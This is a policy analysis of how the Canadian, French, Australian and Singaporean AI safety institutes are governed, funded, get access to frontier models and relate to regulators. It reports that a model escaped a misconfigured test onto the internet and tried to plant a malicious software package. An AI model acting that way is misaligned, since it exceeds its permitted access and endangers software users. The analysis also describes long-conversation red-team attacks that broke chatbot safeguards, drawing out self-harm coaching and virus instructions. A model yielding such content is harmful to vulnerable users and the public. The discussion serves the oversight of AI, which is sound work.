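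The institute is also tied to economic policy, even though a university hosts it. The centre's stated objectives are to enable "industry digitalisation" and to build talent that makes Singapore a trusted hub in the digital economy. According to its website, the institute has the same objectives. Ayres and Champagne made similar economic arguments when they launched the Australian and Canadian institutes, but Singapore wrote the economic purpose into the research centre's own aims.

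The more practical weakness is that the institute relies on a grant. Testing frontier models requires people and computers for years, because every new model has to be tested. A grant with an end date makes it hard to offer permanent jobs, and university careers reward new findings more than repeating a useful test. Australia's branch, by contrast, has permanent funding. IMDA could fix this fairly easily by paying for a permanent testing team at NTU, or by employing one itself, as it may already do.

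Unclear authority would be harder to fix. Teo can answer for IMDA and direct it, but the provision on ministerial directions in IMDA's act gives no similar power over the university. If a test went wrong, she could reasonably say that academics had run it, and NTU could reply that IMDA was the overall agency. No such dispute is known, and the institute's published tests have given little cause for one because they call the models "Model A" and "Model B". The institute says this follows the practice in earlier joint tests, so the anonymity isn't evidence that IMDA is protecting companies. However, a business that learns how to test an agent from the Korean results still can't tell from them which agent to avoid.

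By late 2026 the government had not announced any change to the arrangement. In September Teo compared AI with civil aviation, where thousands of standards and regulations give people the confidence to board a plane, and wrote that "we will need similar set-ups for AI" (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*). She named the institute and AI Verify among the efforts so far and said that Singapore had to strengthen its ability to evaluate advanced models.

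Aviation standards are mostly compulsory, unlike AI Verify and the Starter Kit. If Singapore moves towards binding rules, the people who test a model could end up providing evidence against the company that made it. The university's separation from IMDA would then matter much more than it does now, and the two would have to decide publicly who approves the results.

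## How do the institutes get access to frontier models and classified information?

The four institutes depend mainly on companies' goodwill for access to frontier models. Canada, Australia and Singapore have agreements with AI companies, but none is known to guarantee access to a model before its release. France has no publicly known agreement of this kind. The institutes get classified information from other parts of government. France has an advantage here because its national cybersecurity agency is a member of its institute.

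### What an ordinary customer can't test

Anyone can test a released model by paying to use it. That is enough to find out whether a chatbot is biased or an agent leaks customers' data.

Testing the commercial version of a model isn't enough to assess the most serious risks. A commercial model will normally refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent. The refusal shows that the safeguards worked that time, but not whether the model has the knowledge, which a cleverer request might later extract. To find out, testers need a version with the safeguards switched off. Only the developer can provide one, unless it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), in which case testers can remove the safeguards themselves.

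Testers also need the model before release, so the developer can fix any dangers they find or delay the release. Afterward, a company can still change a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded.

Some of the strongest models are not available to ordinary customers. Anthropic presented its Mythos models in April 2026 as too dangerous for public access and has kept Mythos 5 for verified partners, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). An institute that relied on public access could test only Fable 5, the public version.

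Companies have good reason to be careful about who gets access to their models. BDM reports that Mythos 5 reached the open internet during a badly configured test and tried to put a malicious package in a public software library. Before handing over a model without safeguards, a developer will want to know who is running the test and how secure their computers are.

An institute can get access to a frontier model through an agreement with the developer, if the developer is willing. A legal power to demand the model would work even if the developer refused, but none of the four institutes has that power itself.

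Even with full access to a model, testers may need classified information to judge the results. A chemist can tell whether a model's instructions are correct, but judging how much they would help a real group requires intelligence about which step has been holding that group back.

### What the companies have promised

Australia's agreement with Anthropic provides less access than its announcement suggests. Tim Ayres, the industry minister, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the agreement on 1 April 2026. The published text provides for "technical exchanges and collaborations" with safety bodies, including the Australian institute, but does not mention testing or evaluation (Australian Government, 2026). The two sides did not intend the agreement to have legal effect.

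Anthropic described the same agreement more generously. It promised to share findings on its models' capabilities and risks, and to take part in "joint safety and security evaluations". It also wrote that the agreement "mirrors" its arrangements with the American, British and Japanese institutes, where early access had helped governments form their own view of the technology. Anthropic did not explicitly promise Australia early access, though the comparison could suggest it. The Australian institute might not have been able to use early access at first, since officials had set a deadline of the end of that month to start testing frontier models in-house.

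IMDA, Singapore's digital regulator, signed a memorandum with Microsoft in June 2026. TechNode Global reports that the two will work with the Singapore institute and other government agencies to explore how governments and infrastructure operators could get access to frontier models for purposes such as security testing. They plan to produce a white paper on what these users need and what model providers would have to consider. IMDA and Microsoft will also do joint research on AI agents, build evaluation tools and benchmarks, and exchange findings.

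None of this commits Microsoft to handing over an unreleased model, and no binding obligation is known. Singapore's October 2026 memorandum with Anthropic is closer to the institute's main work because it covers evaluating the company's models. But an agreement to evaluate models does not necessarily cover them before release.

Canada's main partner is Cohere, a Toronto company that builds AI for businesses and governments. Its partnership with the government began in June 2025 and included research with the Canadian institute, as reported in BetaKit's *Cohere bringing AI into public sector through partnerships with Canadian, UK governments*. On 19 August, Evan Solomon, the AI minister, and Joël Lightbound, the minister for government transformation, signed a further memorandum. Its aims were to explore using AI across the public service and to build up Canada's commercial ability to use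 and export AI, according to Motion and Mechatronics.

The August memorandum is non-binding, according to BetaKit's *Feds sign new agreement with Cohere to explore AI uses*. In The Logic's *Ottawa will look at Cohere’s tools*, a spokesperson for Solomon mentioned "discussions around potential future testing or evaluation of its tools". That could mean safety testing, or just officials trying out a product before they buy it. But in its briefing note on the institute, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) gives a memorandum with Cohere, probably the same one, as an example of industry partnerships on "AI safety research and testing".

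There is no known promise of testing before release here either. Even with complete access to Cohere's models, the Canadian institute would learn little about the most capable models, which American companies build.

INESIA, the French institute, has no legal personality, so one of its members or the State would have to sign any agreement with a developer. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, described the institute's first results without explaining how the testers obtained the models. They may have used public versions or published weights, which would have needed no agreement.

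### A broader promise in Paris

On 9 November 2026, France and Canada signed a declaration on AI safety with seven other countries and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) does not list Australia, Singapore, Google or Meta as signatories. The declaration remains open to new signatories, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

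The developers promised to support evaluation by "qualified independent evaluators", but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that already lets one private firm test its models could reasonably say that it complies. The wording does not require it to give a national institute access, either before or after release. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth.

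In another, firmer passage, the signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. The effect of this commitment will depend on the standards each country adopts.

The declaration could do more to help institutes share results than to give them access. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing tools and results. An institute without early access to a model could then at least learn from the findings of an institute that had it.

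### Washington can decide who goes first

Most companies with the strongest models are American, so the US government can override their promises to foreign institutes. In June 2026 it restricted foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic then shut off the models for everyone, saying it could not reliably comply otherwise, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026). The government later lifted the restrictions, and Anthropic gradually restored access.

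In September the White House asked OpenAI, Anthropic and other American companies to let the US government test new frontier models before they shared them with independent evaluators such as the British institute. This was a request, which a company could in principle decline, although the headline of an article in the French journal Le Grand Continent, *Washington refuse qu’Anthropic et OpenAI soumettent leurs derniers modèles d'IA* (2026), presents it as a refusal. Days earlier, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had called for mandatory testing of frontier AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

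Britain is one of America's closest intelligence partners, and its institute is a leader in the field. If British testers have to wait for access, the institutes in Canada, Australia, France and Singapore are unlikely to get it sooner, whichever department they belong to.

### Channels for classified information

Canada's clearest route to sensitive information is a partnership with the United Kingdom that the two governments renewed in London on 13 October 2026. They plan to improve information-sharing, "including through appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting", according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. The Five Eyes is an intelligence partnership between Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States.

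This is documented evidence of a channel, but the channel may not reach the institute. Five Eyes channels mainly connect intelligence and cybersecurity agencies, and ISED is neither. Sensitive British findings would probably go first to a Canadian security agency, which would have to decide who in the institute could see them. ISED does not describe that step. The staff would need the right clearances, and a company might also have set conditions on what the British could share.

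The two governments also plan regular exchanges on frontier capabilities, new risks and evaluation methods, and work on common security standards. They will only explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. This is slightly disappointing, because the earlier partnership already included measures to "facilitate professional exchanges and secondments". According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*, that partnership also gave the Canadian institute a share of the British institute's priority access to computing power for joint research. Some exchanges may have taken place since 2024, but the renewed agreement does not mention any.

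The Cabinet Office, the British institute's new home, published the renewed agreement as *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). An innovation department can therefore work with an institute at the centre of another government without moving its own institute.

In Australia, the institute's AI Risk Advisory team leads engagement with the National Intelligence Community, the group to which the country's intelligence agencies belong, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The institute's testers are in a different team, so they may have to rely on colleagues to pass on what the agencies know. The institute also works with the Australian Signals Directorate, but it is not public whether these links give testers any classified material about AI.

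Australia can also learn from other institutes. Under a memorandum with the United Kingdom, the two countries aim to share information on new AI capabilities and risks and on the best ways to test systems, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). The Australian Government's *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* is a similar agreement that covers joint testing tools and exchanges of talent between the two institutes. Sharing information may be the most practical route for a small institute, since a British finding about a model can be useful even if Australia never gets access to the model.

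France's institute includes security specialists because ANSSI, which reports to the SGDSN, is a member. ANSSI writes that national security experts worked with AI researchers and engineers on the results presented in December 2026. This is better evidence of collaboration than an organisation chart because it describes work they did together. But it doesn't establish that they used intelligence reports, or that researchers from the civilian members could read them.

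Singapore's links are the hardest to trace. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore would be the obvious partner for testing whether a model helps attackers, but TechNode Global's account of the Microsoft agreement mentions only "other Singapore government agencies", which may well include it. Many of the institute's researchers work at a university and are less likely than officials to have security clearances, so IMDA or another agency would probably have to handle any classified part of a test.

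### Does a security parent get better access?

Being under a security body has not visibly helped an institute get access to models. France's institute is the only one of the four under such a body, and the only one without a known agreement with an AI company. The British institute became a leader in testing while it still belonged to the technology department.

Outside the four countries, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, is a useful comparison. It had a security mission and, according to BDM, legal backing from the AI Act, yet it needed months of talks to get Mythos 5. The European Commission's spokesperson attributed the access to constructive collaboration with Anthropic. When ENISA began testing in September 2026, Anthropic had already released version 5.1 to verified organisations, but ENISA did not have it.

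Placing an institute under a security body could, in theory, help or hinder its access to frontier models. The parent body may have secure computers and vetted staff, which should reassure a company lending out an unreleased model. But a company may hesitate to give a model that lacks safeguards to an institute close to the intelligence services, which could have their own uses for a system that is good at hacking. The four countries' experience doesn't show which effect is larger.

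France's arrangement probably does help with access to classified information, unlike access to models, because a tester at ANSSI can ask a colleague about a threat without first persuading another department to help. But this advantage comes mainly from ANSSI's membership in the institute, and an institute under an economic ministry could get some of it by borrowing cleared staff. The British institute worked with the defence laboratory and the Home Office long before it left the technology department. Australia and Canada also have routes to security information, but less direct ones.

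### When the government owns part of the company

An economic parent creates a further problem when it promotes a company whose models its institute may test. The clearest case is Canada, where Prime Minister Mark Carney announced on 29 October 2026 that the government would buy up to C$1.6 billion of shares in Cohere (Prime Minister of Canada, *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI*, 2026). The maximum is 16 times the C$100 million Canada has promised its institute in total. In return for the investment, Cohere will create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada, keep its headquarters there and continue to work with the institute.

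The government is becoming a shareholder in Cohere while exploring the use of the company's products and promoting Canadian AI exports. Solomon, the minister responsible for the institute, signed the 2025 memorandum and publicly supported the investment. Carney said, "It is in all our interests for Cohere to succeed."

If the institute found that a Cohere model was unusually good at helping people write malicious software, publishing the result could reduce the value of the public's shares and embarrass any department that used the product. Officials could protect the company without falsifying a test, by testing another developer's model first or holding the result back until it no longer mattered. There is no known case of this, but outsiders would find it hard to detect.

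Voluntary access depends on good relations, because the institute can't order Cohere to provide a model, and a company that expects a hostile reception can stop cooperating. Other governments also combine business interests with safety work. The UK government's *Memorandum of understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* includes possible research with the British institute in a broader agreement on the benefits of AI. When the Australian Government described the agreement that covers Anthropic's safety work, it also welcomed further investment from the company.

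This is a good reason for an institute to be on friendly terms with companies. It justifies Canada's position less well, because an institute can be friendly with a company without its government owning shares in it. As a partial safeguard, Australia's agreement with Anthropic gives the company no preferential treatment in procurement, grants or regulatory decisions. A similar rule for the Canadian institute could bar ministers from any part in deciding which models it tests or when it publishes the results. Canada could also ask another country's institute to test Cohere's models.

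The government's shares in Cohere could even improve the institute's access to the company's models. The government will pay in stages and expects regular reports on Cohere's commitments, which gives it leverage that the institute lacks. It could require Cohere to give the institute each new model before release, with the safeguards off, and to let the institute publish its findings. The announced condition, that Cohere will keep working with the institute "to champion the safe development and use of advanced AI", is much vaguer.

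## Who can compel AI companies in the four countries?

None of the four institutes can force an AI company to hand over documents, change a model or pay a fine. Other bodies can do some of this, but in Canada, Australia and Singapore their powers come mainly from laws on privacy, consumer protection and online content. In France, the strongest powers over AI companies belong to the European Commission, which enforces the European Union AI Act's rules for the most capable models.

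### Canada's planned regulator

Canada nearly put an AI enforcer in the same department as its institute. Under the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, the minister could have demanded records from companies with high-impact AI systems, ordered audits, and ordered companies to stop using systems that created a serious risk of imminent harm. A senior official in the minister's department would have helped enforce the law. The act was part of Bill C-27, which Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, lists among the government's failed attempts at privacy reform. Nothing since has revived the act's proposed general powers over high-impact AI.

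For now, Canada's most relevant federal regulator is the Privacy Commissioner. The commissioner can investigate a company's use of personal information and go to court, but cannot issue binding orders or fines, as the law firm McCarthy Tétrault explains in *Canada's New Privacy Regulator* (2026).

Canada's federal privacy commissioner upheld a complaint about ChatGPT in 2026, after an investigation that began in 2023. He considered the complaint conditionally resolved because OpenAI had agreed to measures that would "significantly limit" the personal information used in training, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada regarding a joint investigation*. British Columbia's regulator, which applies a provincial law, found the same complaint unresolved, according to the office's *Summary of joint investigation into OpenAI's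 ChatGPT*. The federal commissioner secured changes without the power to order them, but the case took about three years and concerned only privacy.

Canada's government wants a stronger regulator. Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, introduced on 10 June 2026, would create a Digital Safety Commission. Five days later the government tabled Bill C-36, a privacy bill that would rename the commission the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission of Canada and make it responsible for private-sector privacy.

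The commission does not legally exist yet. In early December a parliamentary committee was still hearing witnesses on C-34 and expected to turn to amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). C-36 had not passed either when the November budget set aside C$176.3 million over five years for the commission. That is about C$35 million a year, or three and a half times the Canadian institute's initial average annual funding.

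Setting up the commission could take 18 months, according to BetaKit's *Ottawa earmarks $176 million to establish online super regulator* (2026). The law firm Torys (2026) notes that Cabinet must first designate a minister, appoint members and choose a chair, and that the commission will have to publish its draft regulations for comment. The privacy law may take longer. Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026) gives an expected date of about 2030.

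### What the commission would cover

Bill C-34 deals with AI mostly in the form of chatbots. According to Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026), the bill covers a chatbot if the public can use it online, it holds adaptive, human-like conversations, and it can simulate a lasting relationship with a user. The chatbot must also have enough users to pass a threshold that regulations will set, unless Cabinet designates it. ChatGPT would very likely qualify, but a model that a bank uses to sort documents would not, nor would a model that its developer hasn't released.

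Operators would have to reduce the risk that a chatbot produces any of seven kinds of harmful content, including terrorist content and material that leads a child to self-harm. They would also have to stop it from posing as a human or a licensed professional, manipulating users into emotional attachment, or encouraging violence. If a user talked about suicide or about killing someone, the chatbot would have to break off and direct the user to a crisis service with human staff.

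Each operator would have to publish a digital safety plan with its risk assessments and the measures it has taken. The commission could summon witnesses, demand records and enter premises with a warrant. It could also order an operator to comply, and the Federal Court could enforce its orders. Penalties could reach C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is higher. For offences such as defying an order, the maximum would be C$20 million or 5%.

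It is not settled which minister would answer for the commission. Marc Miller, the culture and identity minister, is defending C-34 in committee, while Evan Solomon, the AI minister, is responsible for C-36. The campaign group OpenMedia says in *Fix Bill C-36* that the commission would report to Solomon. If so, he would answer for AI adoption, the institute that tests AI and the regulator that punishes AI companies.

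In *Canada's Digital Super-Regulator* (2026), Geist objects to the commission's lack of independence. Cabinet would appoint all five members, whereas the Privacy Commissioner reports directly to parliament. McCarthy Tétrault adds that the minister could direct some actions of the commission's privacy head, who would have no fixed term. But the firm is less concerned about this than Geist, since a watchdog most needs independence when it investigates the government. That reply was reasonable in July 2026 but became weaker in October, when the government announced it would buy shares in Cohere, a company the commission might have to investigate.

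The commission and the institute appear to have no formal link. Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, gives the commission its own research, guidance and auditing work without mentioning the institute. The national AI strategy likewise lists the new laws and the institute's extra money as separate actions.

The institute could have informal links with the commission. Anyone in Canada could send the commission a submission about a chatbot's harmful behaviour, and the commission could accredit researchers and order companies to give them data. University scientists with grants from the institute's programme might qualify for accreditation. The commission will also need people who can judge whether a company's safeguards work, and the institute already employs or funds some people with that expertise.

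### France and the AI Office

Under the EU's AI Act, only the European Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models, which it does through its AI Office. National authorities supervise most AI products. But when one company makes both the model and the product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the AI Office can supervise the product too.

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the EU AI Act since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. For models already on the market before the duties began, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Developers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce risks that could affect society at large, and report serious incidents.

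The AI Office can demand documents from a developer, and it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Nobody in Canada, Australia or Singapore has comparable powers over frontier models. But legal powers do not guarantee quick access, as the EU cybersecurity agency's long talks over Mythos 5 showed.

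The act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, in some cases until December 2027 or later. These rules would matter more for INESIA's work on older and simpler systems than for its work on frontier models.

In September 2025 the French government proposed sharing the national part of the work among existing regulators, with the consumer protection and anti-fraud directorate (DGCCRF) coordinating them. The plan needed parliament's approval. The data protection authority (CNIL) can already order a company to stop using personal data unlawfully and fine it up to 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher.

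Under the French plan, ANSSI and PEReN, two of INESIA's members, would give these regulators technical support, so the institute's knowledge should reach the officials who make decisions. INESIA can't open a case itself, but if it found a fault in a frontier model, it could tell the AI Office informally, or a French authority could ask the Commission to use its powers.

### Australia's existing regulators

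Australia's National AI Plan relies on existing laws, which Ayres and Charlton described as "strong" and "adaptive" when they announced the institute. The institute has no statutory powers, but they gave it the job of advising where those laws might need updating.

In Australia, the eSafety Commissioner, the online safety regulator, has the clearest powers over chatbots. In October 2025 the commissioner used the Online Safety Act to make four companies that offer AI companions explain how they protect children. Since March 2026, enforceable industry codes have required chatbot providers to keep children away from sexual material and content that encourages self-harm. If a company fails to comply with a direction to follow a code, a court can impose a penalty of up to A$49.5 million.

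The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner can demand information and order a company to stop a practice that breaks the Privacy Act, but it has to ask a court for the largest penalties. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission can demand documents and sue a company that misleads its customers, for example by advertising a safeguard that doesn't work.

A chatbot that leaks a child's messages could concern all three regulators. Geist points out that the online safety and privacy regulators signed an agreement in April 2026 to coordinate on age checks and platform safety. The institute's coordinating role could help in such cases, since a technical finding alone does not establish which law applies.

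Relying on existing law can leave some dangers outside every regulator's powers. No Australian regulator can require a developer to test a frontier model before release, or to withdraw one because it could help someone build a weapon. The frontier AI regulator that Albanese announced in November 2026 may close this gap, but it has no power over companies yet.

### Singapore's voluntary AI frameworks and binding online rules

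IMDA, the digital regulator, has broad powers over telephone companies, broadcasters and social media. The Telecommunications Act lets it license and fine network operators. Under the Broadcasting Act, which parliament amended in 2022 to deal with online safety, IMDA can order a social media service to block seriously harmful posts for users in Singapore. It can also impose safety codes on large services and fine them up to S$1 million for violations.

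These powers fit AI chatbots poorly. The 2022 rules cover content that social media users can see, so they could apply to an AI-generated image posted there, but probably not to a private conversation with a chatbot on its own website. IMDA could also use its safety code for the largest app stores to make a store restrict children's access to a harmful app, but the developer could leave the model unchanged.

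IMDA has a stronger legal position on privacy, because Singapore's data protection act designates it as the Personal Data Protection Commission. In that role it can demand documents, order a company to stop misusing personal data and impose a fine. For large companies, the maximum fine is 10% of their annual turnover in Singapore. IMDA can compel an AI company to act if its product mishandles personal data, but for most other AI risks it has only voluntary tools such as AI Verify and the Starter Kit. The institute, which IMDA funds, can't use IMDA's legal powers.

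### A flawed chatbot in all four countries

Suppose an institute finds that a popular American chatbot loses its safeguards in long conversations. After an hour, it will coach a depressed teenager in self-harm. It will also give a user who claims to be a student useful instructions for growing a dangerous virus.

Testers could find a flaw like this with an ordinary account. In *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026), Steel, Owen and Bridgman used long conversations to test four widely used chatbots for harms that Canada's online safety bill addresses. About one in three attacks produced harmful content. Gemini supplied it, Claude refused every version of the request, Meta's chatbot blocked the conversation, and ChatGPT fell in between. Some companies can evidently prevent at least some of these failures, which strengthens the case for requiring the others to do so.

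In all four countries, a sensible first step would be for the institute to tell the developer about the flaw and allow a short time to fix it before anyone published the details. A responsible company might fix it within days. The case is harder if the company disputes the finding or delays.

The Canadian institute would then tell Solomon, who could summon the company but could not order it to change the chatbot. He did something similar after the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, when he warned OpenAI to protect children "or the hammer comes down". *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that the institute had access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" by April 2026. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that the company also agreed to set up a direct contact with the federal police and refer people in distress to local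 services. This was quicker than the privacy investigation, but it followed the shooting and weeks of public anger. A minister would have less leverage over a technical flaw that had not yet hurt anyone.

If C-34 were in force, the commission could order the company to deal with the self-harm advice. The virus instructions would be a harder case. The emergency rule would apply to a user who admitted wanting to kill people, but this user claims to be a student. Helpful instructions may not count as encouraging violence, and they are not obviously terrorist content. Regulations could cover new kinds of harmful behaviour, so closing the gap might not require another law.

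In France, INESIA could alert the AI Office and the French authorities. The AI Office could demand the company's test results and repeat the tests, and the Commission could require a fix or, in the worst case, take the model off the European market. The AI Act more clearly covers the virus instructions, because its duties for the most capable models include large-scale risks of this sort. For the self-harm advice, the AI Office could also consider the act's ban on AI that manipulates people or exploits children's vulnerabilities in harmful ways, but it would have to show that the chatbot's behaviour met the legal test.

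The Australian institute would take the self-harm advice to the eSafety Commissioner, who could enforce the codes that protect children. It would probably take the virus instructions to the intelligence and health agencies. They could warn the company and watch for anyone trying to use the information, but none has a clear power to make an American developer change its model. If the company had advertised the chatbot as safe, the consumer regulator could sue for misleading conduct, but a lawsuit would be a slow response to a biological threat.

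In Singapore, the university centre would report the flaw to IMDA, which might be able to act on the self-harm advice through the app stores. IMDA's main option for the virus instructions would be to persuade the developer. Singapore's agreements with AI companies would help, since IMDA would already know whom to call. If the flaw also exposed personal data, IMDA could issue a binding order.

Australia has the clearest law in force covering the self-harm advice, and Canada may soon have a similar one. Only the European Commission has a clear power to intervene over the virus instructions. Police could still investigate a user who tried to make a weapon, and victims could sue the company, but only after someone had acted on the advice or suffered harm.

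### Should the institute that tests also enforce?

The usual argument for separating advice from regulation is that companies are more candid with advisers. A developer may show an adviser its unpublished safety results but deal with a regulator through its lawyers. An institute that depends on voluntary access could lose a lot if it frightened companies away.

The Tumbler Ridge case complicates this argument. OpenAI cooperated with an institute that could not fine it, but only after a minister had threatened the company with legislation. The institute was also advising that minister while the government prepared its online harms bill, so OpenAI had little reason to think that what it showed the institute would have no legal consequences. Companies may be most open with an institute that cannot punish them when someone else can.

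Keeping the institutes focused on technical work is a better reason to separate them from enforcement. An enforcer has to handle complaints, give companies a chance to respond and collect evidence that a court will accept. If an institute did this, the staff who know most about AI agents would spend part of their time on case files, and the testers would probably concentrate on flaws that break a law. The virus instructions might then get less attention in Canada, Australia or Singapore because no law there clearly covers them.

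Because the institutes are separate from regulators, nobody has to act on their findings. A company can dispute a result, and a regulator may have to repeat the test to its own standard of proof while the public keeps using the chatbot. Even where a regulator has the right powers, no law in Canada, Australia or Singapore requires it to respond to the institute.

Governments could let the institutes compel information without turning them into regulators. Canada already has a body like this for transport accidents. Its Transportation Safety Board cannot fine an airline or ground a plane, but it can compel evidence, and the law protects what witnesses tell it. A minister who receives a recommendation from the board must reply in writing within 90 days. An AI institute with similar rules could get information from an unwilling developer and a public answer from the government, while leaving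 penalties to another body.

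## Does the parent department explain what each institute does?

The parent body explains some of what each institute does, but less than its name suggests. It has more effect on who hears an institute's findings and what sensitive information staff can access than on which risks they study. The institutes also differ in form, funding and tasks.

| | Canada | France | Australia | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
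| Parent body | Innovation department (ISED) | Defence and security secretariat (SGDSN) and enterprise directorate (DGE) | Industry department (DISR) | Digital regulator (IMDA), with a university as host |
| Legal form | Office in the department; research runs through CIFAR and the National Research Council | Grouping of four existing bodies, without legal personality | Branch of the department | University centre that IMDA designated |
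| Funding | C$50 million over five years (C$10 million a year); another C$50 million promised in 2026, period unknown | No separate budget known | A$29.8 million over four years (A$7.45 million a year), then A$7.9 million a year | S$50 million over five years for the whole centre, including work on privacy and digital identity |
| Main tasks | Funding safety research, some testing, international work | Security evaluations, support for regulators | Monitoring risks, testing, advising agencies | Developing test methods, studying effects on society |
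| Main audience | Researchers and policy officials | Security officials and regulators | Government agencies and regulators | Companies that test AI, and policymakers |
| Route to the public | Its own blog and CIFAR's announcements | Websites of the SGDSN and the members | Mainly the National AI Centre | Its own website and IMDA's free testing tools |

Only the Canadian and Australian sums can be compared by year. The two countries' dollars are worth roughly the same, so Canada's initial funding is about a third higher per year. But CIFAR's share leaves C$4.6 million a year for the ISED office and the National Research Council, so Australia spends more inside government.

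The same calculation gives S$10 million a year for Singapore, but that figure is misleading because the grant predates the institute and also pays for other work. France has no total to divide, and adding up the members' budgets would not help because ANSSI and Inria do much besides testing AI.

### Canada and Australia have similar parents and different institutes

If the parent body decided the remit, the Canadian and Australian institutes should be the most alike of the four. Both ministers argued at the launch that safe AI would raise productivity, and both are responsible for promoting the industry that their institute studies.

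The Canadian and Australian institutes do quite different work. Canada's mostly funds researchers, many of whom choose their own topics. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, its priorities for 2025–26 were assessing risks, studying how AI systems work and interact with the real world, and finding new techniques to make them safer. Australia's institute is a team of officials who watch for risks and check whether other agencies have dealt with them. The Canadian institute is not known to check on other agencies in this way.

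Official summaries can obscure the differences between institutes. In the OECD's policy database, the entry *Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI Canada)* (2026) lists three core activities: evaluating advanced models, developing test methods, and international coordination. This description would fit almost any member of the International Network, and it omits the research grants that take more than half of the institute's founding money.

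The two institutes have different tasks, but because their parent departments are similar, they share a weakness, which is that each is under a minister who wants more people to use AI.

### France and the effect of a security parent

The best evidence that a parent body shapes an institute's remit comes from France. INESIA is the only one of the four institutes with a security body in charge, and in December 2026 ANSSI presented all four of INESIA's lines of work as a response to national security risks. The other three institutes have published or funded more work than INESIA on everyday failures, such as dialect bias and AI agents that leak data while doing office work.

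The DGE has been INESIA's parent for as long as the SGDSN has, so joint steering alone should have produced a mixture of their priorities. ANSSI's membership may explain INESIA's security focus better than the SGDSN's steering role does, because ANSSI's experts already work on attacks.

Institutes whose parent department doesn't handle security also do security work. The British institute planned tests for cyberattacks and weapons when it belonged to a technology department. The French institute's work on information manipulation looks like a job inherited from the SGDSN's foreign-interference unit, but the US centre has a similar task and belongs to the Department of Commerce. In *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, NIST lists assessing "malign foreign influence" from adversaries' AI systems among the centre's tasks. Having a parent that handles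 security may still make security work more likely.

### Singapore and the effect of a parent that regulates

The institute's published tests are about how to test well, and none of them checks whether companies comply with IMDA's binding rules for AI. Although IMDA is a regulator, it has few such rules.

Singapore's institute runs its joint tests on Moonshot, a free toolkit from the regulator IMDA, and anyone can then use the toolkit to repeat some of them. This gives the institute a way to reach companies, which the French and Canadian institutes lack. But it comes from IMDA's habit of building software that companies can choose to use, and an industry department could do the same.

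The institute's most distinctive topic, AI in languages other than English, probably reflects the country more than the regulator. Singapore has four official languages, and its neighbours speak many more. Singapore AISI runs workshops and red-teaming challenges with partners in South-East Asia and the wider Asia-Pacific region. It has also worked with Japan's institute on translating local safety benchmarks, and with Canada's on whether an AI model that marks other models' answers is consistent across languages.

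### Britain's institute changed its topics first and its parent later

The British and American institutes both shifted their focus towards security in 2025 while they belonged to economic or technology departments, which suggests that the parent department alone does not explain what an institute does.

Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, announced the institute's new name, AI Security Institute, at a security conference in Munich in February 2025. According to Government Technology's *New vision set out for AI Security Institute*, the institute would focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It stayed in Kyle's department.

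Kyle played down the change, telling the UK Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on" and that its work did not centre on deciding what counts as bias. But the 2023 plan had included tests for bias, so the remit did narrow, at least on paper.

In July 2026 the Prime Minister broke up Britain's technology department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office. Its topics are not known to have changed since, but they had changed earlier without a change of parent department. This is evidence against the idea that the parent department decides the remit, though the move was only a few months old in December.

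The institute now works closer to the Prime Minister. Jade Leung, its former chief technology officer, became its vice-chair and also advises the government's AI Taskforce on security, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). On 29 November the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote directly to Andy Burnham, the Prime Minister, whose office published the letter the next day. Before the move, Leung was already both the Prime Minister's AI adviser and the institute's chief technology officer, so some of this closeness may predate the new arrangement.

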